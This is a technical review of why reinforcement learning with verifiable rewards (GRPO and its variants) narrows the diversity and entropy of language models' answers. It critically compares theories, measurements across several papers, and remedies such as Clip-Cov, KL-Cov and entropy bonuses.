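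Changing the learning rate would help separate the two causes. With a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many steps, the preference has the same total effect, but the noise shrinks by a factor of about three. Larger groups also reduce the noise. With less noise, a near-tie would last longer, although any gap that arose would still grow.

In GRPO, both forces stop when every sample in the group is correct, because all advantages are then zero. REINFORCE without a baseline would keep raising the probability of whichever answer it had just sampled, even if the policy were always correct. Chance alone could then concentrate the policy on a single answer.

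Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible once a right answer becomes too rare to appear in most groups. Even a better answer recovers slowly when it is that rare, and the reward does nothing to make an equally good one more likely again.

The simulation gives each solution a single logit, but language models do not. In their theory, Lochab and colleagues let each "solution" stand for a cluster of responses that use the same strategy. But the gradient acts on individual responses (or tokens), so the size of the cluster matters. If every response had its own logit, the logits for a strategy with 100 equally likely wordings would each rise 100 times more slowly than the logit for an equally common strategy with one wording.

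### Right answers that the samples miss

A second kind of luck can arise in a single round of sampling. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a simplified training run that draws $N$ responses from the base model and gives a reward of 1 to the correct ones. Every other response counts as 0, including correct responses that were not drawn. The model then moves to the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective for these estimated rewards.

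Their first proposition describes a selection bias. A right response gains probability only if it turns up in the sample, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-\pi_{\text{base}})^N.$$

In the earlier example with right answers A (0.30) and B (0.10), eight samples include A 94% of the time and B 57% of the time. If they include A but miss B, the optimum changes the ratio of A to B from 3:1 to 22:1 at $\beta=0.5$, and to about 66,000:1 at $\beta=0.1$. This loss of diversity occurs even with a perfect optimizer, but it depends on treating an unseen answer as wrong forever. A model that keeps sampling during training can still find B later.

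The second proposition describes a reinforcement bias. If the samples reveal every right answer, then the probability each one gains is proportional to its base probability:

$$\pi^*(y)-\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y).$$

At $\beta=0.5$, for example, A gains 0.32 and B gains 0.11. Gai and colleagues count this as sharpening, but the ratio of A to B stays at 3:1 because the gains are proportional to the starting probabilities. The proposition restates a property of the tilted optimum and does not explain why a policy would be narrower than that optimum.

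For wrong answers, they describe the reverse, in which likely errors lose more probability than rare ones and the distribution over errors becomes flatter. The same formula implies that likely errors lose more probability, but not that the distribution flattens, because the probabilities of all wrong answers shrink by the same factor and keep their ratios. Flattening does occur under the ordinary policy gradient, where each wrong answer's logit falls in proportion to its probability.

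### Whether expected reward is to blame

The natural gradient maximizes expected return without changing the relative probabilities of equally good outcomes. This contradicts the claim in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the objective makes collapse inevitable whatever the exploration strategy or optimizer. Under the ordinary gradient, the presence of worse outcomes drives the probabilities of equally good ones apart, and this stops when the worse outcomes are gone.

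The paper's simplest simulation is a grid with two end points of equal reward. Thirty-five paths lead to end point A and seven to B. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both early in training, but by the end nearly every path it took led to A.

It is less clear that the theorem explains this. If each end point had one logit, A would start out five times as likely as B and win. If each path had one logit and all 42 paths started equally likely, the expected gradient would be the same for every path and the ratio would stay at 5:1. The policy might then settle on a single path by chance, and that path would lead to A five times out of six. But the policy chooses one step at a time, and paths share steps, so neither version of the theorem applies directly. The entropy bonus probably favours A too, since more paths lead there, although it would not eliminate B by itself.

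A larger grid has several high-reward regions arranged symmetrically. In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL each settled on a single region and ended equally far from the target distribution. FlowRL aims to match the distribution of rewards instead of maximizing expected reward, so the expected-reward objective is unlikely to be the whole cause of the collapse.

Inverse probability scaling, the paper's remedy, divides each reward by the outcome's probability, which it estimates from the outcome's frequency in the group. In two dimensions, it recovered all the regions and cut the distance to the target from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

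The method also worked with a language model, Gemma 3 4B, on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers. The figures are the percentages of valid answers that the trained models produced:

| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, but there is no figure for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much variety GRPO removed. Performance also depended on the settings, ranging from 18% to 44% on causal graphs, with no steady trend as groups grew from 8 to 64 samples.

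HypoSpace suits the method because a program can check whether two responses give the same answer. If every proof or essay in a group counted as a distinct outcome, all would have the same frequency, so dividing by frequency would change nothing.

### Strategies that are nearly tied

Real solutions to a problem are rarely exactly tied. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group responses into strategies according to how they react to training. Two responses belong to the same strategy if an update that favours one also favours the other and both react similarly to updates from other responses. Among correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these groups roughly matched recognizable solution methods.

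Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, GRPO and two of its variants eventually put at least $1-\zeta$ of the probability for a prompt on one strategy. This takes far fewer steps than there are tokens in a response. The learning rate $\eta$ and the response length $L$ must satisfy $L\ll1/\eta\ll L^3$, as they do when $\eta$ is $10^{-6}$ and $L$ is 1,000 tokens.

The proof uses the claim that distinct strategies almost surely differ in fitness, a measure of how strongly the current updates favour each one. The theorem therefore does not cover exact ties. Fitness is averaged over the whole training set, so two methods that solve a given problem equally often can still differ in fitness if one is more useful on other problems. This is a plausible reason for a general method to displace a specialized one, but it is a different cause from the preference for likely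 answers.

The proof also treats advantages as nearly constant while the strategies compete. This assumption is doubtful once the model solves a problem almost every time, because the advantage of a correct answer is then close to zero and the competition slows down.

Huang and colleagues developed the theory to explain the sudden drops in accuracy they observed late in training with five recipes. Concentration alone would not cause such a drop, since the 20-token policy stayed accurate as it collapsed. They add a second theorem, which states that accuracy across many problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. They exempt GPQA, a science benchmark with four options per question, because its unrelated questions can share the same answer.

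### Rewards for agreement

Some training methods reward answers for being probable. Test-time reinforcement learning, for example, has no answer key and rewards a response for agreeing with the majority of its group. Hwang and Hwang model a single problem with $n$ possible answers, where the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it. The answers are otherwise equally good. A term of strength $c$ in the loss pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution.

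They prove that there are three regimes:

| Strength of the pull | For n = 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $c<\frac1n$ | Below 0.10 | The answer that starts with the highest probability takes over |
| Between the two limits | 0.10 to 0.28 | The starting policy decides |
| $c>\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ | Above 0.28 | The policy becomes uniform |

In the middle regime, if one answer leads with a probability $M$ below one half and the others are equally likely, preventing collapse requires $c>\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$. With ten answers, $c$ must exceed 0.18 when the leader has 20% and 0.27 when it has 40%, so intervening early requires a smaller $c$.

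With an agreement reward, the ordinary and natural gradients have the same limits, whereas with right-or-wrong rewards the natural gradient preserves the relative probabilities of equally good answers. The agreement reward gives more probable answers a higher advantage, so removing the extra factor $\pi$ from the update does not prevent collapse. Collapse under self-consistency training is therefore weak evidence that training with an answer key would do the same.

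The thresholds depend heavily on details of the reward. In groups of 16 with ten possible answers, they are 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward but 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority reward. The exploration term must also be stronger if GRPO divides the reward, but not the exploration term, by the standard deviation.

Hwang and Hwang tested a bonus for rare answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When added before the division, the bonus prevented collapse and kept more right answers among the samples. It raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right but made single answers less accurate. This loss of accuracy is consistent with the theory, because exploration applied equally to all answers can preserve a right answer but cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one.

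### Rare tokens that gain later

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that the narrowing can reverse if training continues long enough. They simulated three actions with groups of two samples and a learning rate of 0.1. A common action earned some reward, a rare one earned more, and a third earned nothing. At first the common action displaced the unrewarded one, while the rare action hardly changed. Later the comparisons were mostly between the rare action and the common one, and the rare action took over.

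This is the slow escape that the convergence theorems describe, and the second stage began only because the rare action earned a higher reward. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers normally all earn a reward of 1, and justify using different rewards by citing GRPO's probability ratios. But those ratios average to 1 over samples from the older policy, so they do not give one correct answer a lasting advantage over another.

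The two-stage view is more convincing for individual tokens, whose expected rewards can differ, but it includes no mechanism by which a different but equally correct approach could regain lost probability.

### What the remedies do to a tie

Several of these papers also propose ways to preserve variety. They do not all aim for the same split between equally good answers.

An entropy bonus encourages an even split among the correct tokens but also raises the probability of errors, and both effects grew with the bonus's strength in the 20-token simulation. Lochab and colleagues state a theorem that a sufficiently weak bonus leaves no probability on wrong answers. The theorem is false, because at the optimum with a bonus of strength $\tau$, each wrong answer is $e^{-1/\tau}$ times as likely as each right one. With three right and 17 wrong tokens, errors would take 3.7% of the probability at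 $\tau=0.2$.

Gai and colleagues found that the benefit of an entropy bonus depends on how many right answers a task has. On logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 distinct solutions, the bonus lowered the chance of at least one success in eight attempts by 9%. On an arithmetic game with 15.7 solutions per problem, it raised that chance by 3.4%.

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which Lochab and colleagues propose, tries to even out only the right answers. Its objective is

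$$\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q),$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of right answers, $q$ is the split among them and $u$ is an even split. For a tabular policy, the exact gradient gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(1-\tau-Z)(q_1-q_2).$$

At $\tau=0.2$, the gap between two right answers therefore continues to widen until accuracy reaches 80%, and only then begins to close.

The practical version instead redistributes GRPO's advantages among the correct responses, giving more to unlikely ones. In a tabular policy with large groups, this slows the widening of the gap to $1-\tau$ times its original rate but never reverses it. However, Lochab and colleagues report that UCPO kept the split nearly even in their simulation, and more even at higher $\tau$.

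The language-model experiments used $\tau=0.2$. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts rose from 68.4% to 73.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, while single-answer accuracy stayed at about 34%. A smaller model gained 3.5 points on the first measure and lost 2 on the second. These gains don't cleanly test the tabular account, because UCPO's weights are inversely proportional to the probability of the whole response, and long responses can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the formula gives nearly all of the redistributed fifth to the least likely right response in the group.

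Differential smoothing, from Gai and colleagues, subtracts $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{base}}$ from the reward of right answers only. Under the KL-regularized objective, this makes the optimal probability of a right answer proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{1-\gamma/\beta}$. If the base model favours one right answer over another by 3:1, the ratio falls to 1.7:1 at $\gamma=\beta/2$ and 1:1 at $\gamma=\beta$. With larger $\gamma$, the rarer answer becomes more likely than the other. The full method also penalizes unlikely errors. In one comparison, ordinary GRPO scored 9.5 points above the base model with one attempt but 3.8 points below it with 8,192. Differential smoothing scored 12.7 points above the base model with one attempt and 1.6 points above it with 8,192. The bonus may also favour longer responses, because they have lower log-probabilities.

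Huang and colleagues' Mesh Learning instead penalizes differences in how much each strategy's log-probability has grown since the start of training. Equal growth would preserve the strategies' original probability ratios, as the tilted optimum does. During training, prompts suggest four different methods for each problem. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest, Mesh Learning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43.3% to 56.7%, or about four more problems out of 30. The prompts alone gave no improvement over GRPO.

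Yao and colleagues' remedy is to train only on responses with below-average reward. This should not help in a tabular policy with right-or-wrong rewards. Let $p$ be the probability of a right answer. Penalizing a wrong answer raises the probabilities of the right ones in proportion to their current values, and the expected update is exactly $p$ times the ordinary one. The policy therefore takes the same path more slowly and loses the same variety.

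In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, training on these responses alone raised entropy on test problems above the base model's. On the 2025 AIME, the trained model solved 66.7% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% for both GRPO and the base model. On the 2024 AIME, it and GRPO both solved 73.3%, compared with 66.7% for the base model. The rise in entropy must come from something the tabular simulations leave out, such as shared weights or the way a penalty for a whole response spreads over its tokens.

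## Measurements of entropy and covariance in language-model training

Several groups have recorded entropy during ordinary language-model training runs, and a few have checked whether its changes follow the covariance between log-probability and advantage.

### The size and timing of the loss

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. In every run, the average entropy per token dropped sharply at the start and then declined towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in validation accuracy came within the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, these had risen to 94% and 93%.

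The three-answer example behaves similarly under exact gradients. In training to 99.9% reward, 89% of the entropy loss occurs in the first 18% of the time. But almost any process that approaches a limit slows down this way, so the timing is weak evidence for any particular cause.

How much entropy a model loses depends on the setup. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, for about 400 steps. Its entropy started at 0.366 nats per token. They also trained a general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In both, final entropy was lower when they took more updates from each batch of samples:

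| Updates per batch | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.038 |

With one update per batch, the Qwen model kept about a third of its entropy, and with four it kept 5%. The greater loss could come from using outdated samples or from taking four times as many steps at the same learning rate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared one update per batch with eight on the same Qwen model and gave the single update a learning rate 2.8 times as high. The two entropy curves were very similar, both starting at about 0.25 nats and falling to almost zero, mostly within the first 50 batches.

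So fresh samples alone do not prevent entropy loss, which is expected because the derivation already assumes them. It is less clear why Xu and colleagues' on-policy run lost so much more entropy than Jin and colleagues' run. It had a higher learning rate, and its batches had only 256 responses instead of 4,096, which makes the updates noisier. Petrenko and colleagues did find a large difference between methods. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO, a strictly on-policy method that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, lost considerably less. Here too, GRPO made several updates from each batch.

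Entropy also fell further when training used fewer distinct prompts. When Jin and colleagues replaced about 17,000 prompts with a random selection of 616, final entropy was 0.029 instead of 0.118. Over 400 steps with 256 prompts each, a prompt would come up about 166 times in the smaller set and about six times in the full set. This fits the tabular case, in which repeated updates push the policy in each context closer to a corner of the simplex.

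They also measured the entropy of the model's predictions on the text of the prompts. Reinforcement learning never trains the model to write prompts, so a tabular policy's entropy there would not change. The Qwen model's entropy fell anyway, and it fell further on competition mathematics, which resembled the training data, than on instruction-following prompts. Updates to the responses must therefore have changed the model's predictions in contexts that were not updated directly.

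The wording of responses was also less varied when entropy was lower. The rank correlation between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in the responses was 0.88 for Qwen and 0.89 for Llama. That share measures variety in phrasing and does not show whether the responses used different methods of solution.

### A law linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one formula describes the relation between entropy and accuracy in all their runs:

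$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

Here $R$ is validation accuracy, $H$ is the average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ are positive coefficients that depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches its maximum, $b-a$.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps for the Qwen2.5 family and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The algorithms GRPO, RLOO and PRIME gave nearly the same curve, and the coefficients varied smoothly with model size. They conclude that training trades entropy for reward and that accuracy stops improving when entropy runs out. They caution that the relation may not be universal, because work with other models or with older samples found different patterns.

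A good fit reveals little about the cause. Within a run, accuracy rises, entropy falls and both level off at about the same time, so a smooth curve with two free coefficients will probably fit well whatever connects them. The covariance identity does not imply this curve either. According to the law, the accuracy gained per nat of entropy lost is $a\,e^H$, which falls by a factor of only 2.1 as entropy goes from 0.90 to 0.15 nats. Over the same range in the three-answer example, the reward gained per nat falls by a factor of about 16. (A single prompt need not behave like a whole validation set, of course.)

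A better test is to stop entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still rises. Jin and colleagues did this with a bonus that switches on when entropy drops below its starting value and grows stronger until entropy recovers. Entropy first fell sharply, then rose and fluctuated around the starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run.

We can use their results to check the law numerically. Choosing $a$ and $b$ to match the untrained model and the ordinary run with four updates per batch gives $a\approx58$ and $b\approx104$, in percentage points. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

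| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy from the law | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.366 | 20.4 (fitted) | 20.4 |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 (fitted) | 45.0 |
| GRPO, 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 38.7 | 44.1 |
| GRPO, 4 updates, entropy held near its start | 0.309 | 25.0 | 45.4 |

These figures are rough, because the accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint and the entropies from its last step, but the 20-point error in the last row is hard to attribute to that mismatch. Cui and colleagues state their law only for training without such interventions, so the run in that row doesn't directly contradict it. The run with one update per batch is within the law's scope, though, and its accuracy is more than five points above the prediction.

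These runs also give little support to the idea that low entropy puts a ceiling on accuracy. If it did, preserving entropy should have raised accuracy substantially, but it raised the five-benchmark average by only 0.4 points and AIME 2024 by about 2.5. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right rose from 71.3% to 73.8%.

Preserving entropy helped more in another study. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) filtered samples to steer entropy along a chosen path, and accuracy kept improving for up to four times as long. (This is not the Li group that proved the exponential lower bound.) Li, Wang and colleagues too argue that changes in entropy are not directly tied to performance. When Cui and colleagues intervened to control entropy, they also saw no relation between its level and performance.

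Low entropy may matter more for what a model can learn next. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on contest mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by using apps, and also in the reverse order. In both orders, the model first trained with GRPO did worse in the second stage than models whose first stage had preserved more entropy. Slow escape from near-deterministic policies would produce this result, but the methods also differed in other respects.

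They also report that test accuracy is higher at checkpoints with more cumulative entropy (the total over all training steps so far). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total can only grow during training, and accuracy usually rises too.

Across finished models, the correlation between entropy and accuracy is positive on some benchmarks and negative on others. For the versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Jin and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between entropy and single-attempt accuracy was between −0.15 and 0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks, 0.63 on instruction following, and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The strong negative correlation on coding may be due to sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A model with higher entropy then chooses tokens more randomly, and a single bad token can break a program.

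### A test in favour of the covariance account

Cui and colleagues tested the covariance result by training Qwen2.5-7B with on-policy GRPO. They treated each whole response as one action and divided its log-probability by its length. For each prompt, they computed the covariance across the group of responses between this log-probability and the product of probability and advantage, then averaged over the batch. The covariance and the entropy lost per step followed similar curves over training, with both large early on and later settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones.

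The paper's abstract describes the two quantities as having "matched exactly", but the evidence is a visual comparison of two curves. Two curves that start high and decline look alike even if their step-to-step changes are unrelated. The covariance must also shrink as entropy approaches zero. As a model becomes more certain, the average log-probabilities of its responses approach zero and vary little between responses, while GRPO keeps the spread of the advantages constant.

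They also did not measure exactly the quantity in the theorem, which contains the actual probability of a response. For a long response, that probability is around $e^{-50}$. If the division by length also applies to this factor, it becomes a typical probability per token, such as 0.74 for a response that averages 0.3 nats per token. In that case, the factor hardly varies between responses to the same prompt, so the test cannot distinguish the ordinary gradient's covariance from the natural gradient's. In effect, it measures whether more probable responses have higher advantages.

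Other measurements also show that responses with higher rewards tend to be more probable. Li and colleagues found that during GRPO training of Qwen3-4B-Base, responses with positive advantages consistently had higher log-likelihoods than those with negative ones. Jin and colleagues found that before training, right responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally had higher average probabilities per token than wrong ones. After training, both kinds were more probable and the gap between them was narrower. In the tabular theory with right-or-wrong rewards, the gap in log-probability equals the entropy lost per unit of reward gained under the natural gradient, so a narrowing gap is consistent with the slowdown in entropy loss.

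The lower covariance on hard prompts also fits this account. With GRPO's standardized advantages, the natural-gradient covariance is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the gap in mean log-probability between right and wrong answers, where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. The square root is the same for a prompt that the model solves 25% of the time as for one that it solves 75% of the time, so the lower covariance on hard prompts probably reflects a smaller gap. The gap would be smaller if the most likely answers to hard problems are often wrong.

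Li and colleagues also tried to remove the tabular assumption from the theory. They prove that reinforcing a sampled token lowers entropy whenever the token's log-probability exceeds a baseline, which is a weighted average of the log-probabilities of the tokens it displaces. The result assumes only that steps are small, but the weights are the probability changes the update produces, so applying the result requires already knowing the update. In their measurements, the average log-likelihood of the samples was well above the baseline. They conclude that the condition always holds, but the average could be well above the baseline even if the condition failed for many rare tokens.

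### Correlations close to zero

Jin and colleagues looked for a link from step to step in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They recorded the token-level covariance in both its ordinary-gradient and its natural-gradient form and computed the rank correlation of each with the loss of entropy at the same step. If the covariance determines the loss, the correlation should be clearly positive. It was not:

| Updates per batch | Ordinary-gradient covariance | Natural-gradient covariance |
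|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

In three further runs, which dropped or reweighted tokens according to the sign of their advantage, the correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.05. Most of these are hard to distinguish from zero, because with about 400 independent steps, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around ±0.05.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimizer is responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and they trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. This remains a hypothesis, since they report no run with plain gradient steps. Its simplest version looks doubtful. In a tabular policy, Adam would largely cancel the factor $\pi$, which should make the natural-gradient covariance the better predictor, but it did no better than the other covariance.

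A more direct test would record the changes in the logits, because their covariance with log-probability gives the first-order change in entropy under any optimizer. If this covariance predicted the entropy change but the covariance between advantage and log-probability did not, the error would be in how the account derives logit changes from advantages.

Noise may explain much of the result. In the run with one update per batch, entropy fell by about 0.25 nats over 400 steps, an average of 0.0006 nats per step, but the change from one step to the next was as large as a few hundredths of a nat. If entropy is measured on a new batch of prompts at each step, as it was in the runs of Cui and colleagues, most of that change may come from the different prompts rather than the update, and this noise would hide even a real link.

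The covariance is also a small difference between large opposing contributions. Cui and colleagues ranked the tokens of Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step by their contribution to the covariance. The average over all tokens was 0.003. The top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146, and the net is only about 2% of the combined magnitude of the two halves. The top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1 and contributed twice the net total, so a slightly different sample of tokens could change the sign.

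### Likely for the batch or likely in context

In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared predicted and actual changes in token-level entropy during GRPO training. For three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.04 to 0.08 for Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate and 0.61 to 0.72 for Hao, Wang and colleagues' own formula.

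They attribute the difference to an assumption that all prompts in a batch have the same entropy. The covariance identity compares a token's log-probability with the average for its own context, whereas the token-level estimate of Cui and colleagues subtracts the average for the whole batch.

Suppose, for example, that half of the tokens come from contexts where the next token is certain, and the other half come from contexts with four equally likely options. Within each context, all possible tokens have the same log-probability, 0 in the first case and −1.39 in the second. The covariance in each context is therefore zero, and entropy doesn't change to first order. But if correct responses happen to pass through more of the certain contexts, the covariance over the whole batch is positive and wrongly predicts a fall in entropy.

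The formula of Hao and colleagues uses the entropy $H(s)$ of each context $s$:

$$\Delta H(s)\approx-\frac{\eta}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{A}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\pi(1-\pi)\big(\log\pi+H(s)\big)\right],$$

where $L$ is the total length of the responses in the group and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability under the policy that generated the samples. Clipped tokens contribute nothing.

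This estimate has a linear correlation of about 0.4 with the true changes, so it accounts for less than a fifth of their variance, and Hao and colleagues are too generous in calling it tight. It isn't exact even for a tabular policy, because with fresh samples it weights tokens by $1-\pi$ where the exact expression has $\pi$. If we leave out the constant $1/L$, it gives an entropy change of $-0.035\eta$ in the three-answer example instead of $-0.057\eta$. It still ranks the changes fairly well, unlike the covariance estimate.

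Xu and colleagues replaced $1-\pi$ in this formula with $(1-\pi)^2$, which gives only about $-0.009\eta$ in the example. Their estimate, summed over all tokens, was strongly negative during the 50 steps in which entropy collapsed and close to zero afterwards. Like the curves of Cui and colleagues, this shows agreement with the change in entropy over the whole run, but not from step to step.

The tests differ in several ways at once:

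| Test | Model | Predictor | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Covariance across responses to the same prompt | Change in average entropy | Similar curves |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Covariance across tokens | Change in average entropy | Correlation of −0.08 to −0.04 in ordinary runs |
| Hao and colleagues | Three Qwen models | Covariance across tokens | Token-level entropy change | Correlation of 0.04 to 0.08 |
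| Hao and colleagues | Three Qwen models | Formula with each context's entropy | Token-level entropy change | Correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Similar formula, summed over tokens | Average entropy | Negative while entropy fell |

The choice of model probably does not explain the conflict, since the token-level covariance also failed on the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Hao and colleagues tested. The optimizer is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. If Hao and colleagues trained with an adaptive optimizer, as is usual, their formula worked reasonably well even though it also assumes plain gradient steps and separate logits.

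The remaining difference is how each group computed and compared the covariance. Cui and colleagues compared only responses to the same prompt, which removes differences between prompts, and they judged the trend over the whole run. Jin and colleagues worked with individual tokens and single steps, where sampling noise and differences between contexts are largest. Computing both measures in the same run would show how much each choice matters.

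### Numerical precision

Petrenko and colleagues reversed an entropy collapse by changing the numerical precision when training Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose looser upper clipping limit (0.28 instead of 0.2) should help preserve entropy. The looser limit had this effect only after they stopped rounding the log-probabilities and switched the training from bfloat16 to float16, another 16-bit number format.

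Bfloat16 covers a wider range of numbers than float16 but with less precision. Around a log-probability of −10, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, compared with about 0.008 in float16. Rounding two such log-probabilities to bfloat16 can change the ratio between the probabilities by up to 6%, a large error when the clipping limit is 20%. Float16 also brought the probabilities from the software that generates responses closer to those from the software that computes the updates. When these probabilities differ, even training that takes one update per batch is slightly off-policy.

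Petrenko and colleagues suggest that numerical artefacts may have caused some of the entropy collapse in earlier reports. This is plausible for methods like DAPO, whose clipping is supposed to raise entropy. Ordinary GRPO may still lose entropy at higher precision, because the rounding error they analyse acts through clipping, which has no effect when each batch is used for a single update. The models of Jin and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues lost most of their entropy in that setting too. Petrenko and colleagues also changed the rounding and the number format together, so it is unclear from their comparison which change reversed the trend.

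Both DAPO runs started with the same policy and task, so their initial covariance was essentially the same. If the opposing contributions cancel as closely in these runs as they did in Qwen2.5-7B, a small but consistent error in the updates would be enough to make entropy fall instead of rise.

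## Experiments that alter the covariance during training

The step-by-step correlation between the covariance and the drop in entropy is close to zero in some runs, but noise could hide a real effect. Changing the updates is a better test. If entropy falls because training reinforces likely tokens and penalizes rare ones, weakening those updates should keep entropy up.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues begin with how unevenly tokens contribute to the covariance. For each sampled token $y_i$ in a batch they compute

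$$c_i=\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big),$$

where the bars are averages over the batch. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, $c_i$ averaged 0.003 over all tokens, 1.39 over the top 2% and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Their two methods act only on tokens with high values.

Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with $c_i$ between 1 and 5, totaling 0.02% of the batch, and sets their gradients to zero. KL-Cov selects the 0.2% of tokens with the highest $c_i$ (0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter model) and penalizes any change in their probabilities from the policy that generated the batch. In the pseudo-code, the penalty is the absolute change in log-probability. Once a token with an advantage of −1 starts to become less likely, the penalty roughly cancels the policy gradient and the token's probability stops falling. A token with an advantage of −2 still loses probability,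 but about half as fast as it would without the penalty.

Both methods kept entropy up. By the time entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. The size of the effect also followed the strength of the intervention, since entropy rose when Clip-Cov removed more tokens or KL-Cov used a larger penalty. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks improved too, especially for the larger model:

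| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO, upper clipping limit 0.28 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

(These are the published averages. Plain means of the seven scores differ from them by up to 1.3 points and put Clip-Cov slightly ahead of KL-Cov on the smaller model.)

*What Broke & Why (2026)*, a practitioners' report on reinforcement learning, recommends Clip-Cov with the same 0.02% ratio after broader fixes. Its description of the affected tokens as confident choices that training is reinforcing too aggressively seems wrong. A token's log-probability cannot exceed zero, so it can be above the batch average by at most the average surprisal, which is about equal to the entropy. With one right response in a group of eight, that response's advantage is 2.65, the highest possible. At an entropy of 0.37 nats, where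 Qwen2.5-Math-7B started in the runs of Jin and colleagues, a token in a right response can therefore reach a $c_i$ of at most about 0.97, which is below Clip-Cov's lower bound of 1.

So nearly all the tokens that Clip-Cov removes must be rare tokens in wrong responses, unless entropy is much higher than this. Penalizing such tokens lowers entropy, as the table of four cases predicts, and Clip-Cov slows the decline in entropy mainly by leaving some of them unpenalized.

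This also explains how a batch-wide covariance can be a useful filter even when it predicts poorly. A token with a log-probability of −4 is unusually rare in almost any context, so errors in the average hardly matter for extreme values.

The pseudo-code for KL-Cov drops GRPO's usual clipping of probability ratios, so the comparison with GRPO changes two things at once. When Jin and colleagues removed only the clipping from GRPO, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.067 nats. KL-Cov reached 0.197 nats in the same setup, so the missing clipping probably accounts for only part of its effect.

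### Entropy bonuses and reference penalties

Cui and colleagues first tried the standard remedies. An entropy bonus had little effect with a coefficient of 0.0001 or 0.001 and made entropy explode with one of 0.01. At 0.005 entropy stayed stable, but accuracy was no better than with the other baselines. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilized entropy, but accuracy fell.

Others found the entropy bonus equally hard to tune. In Jin and colleagues' runs, a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the loss of entropy, but 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training. Xu and colleagues used 0.01, and entropy began to grow out of control after about 400 steps.

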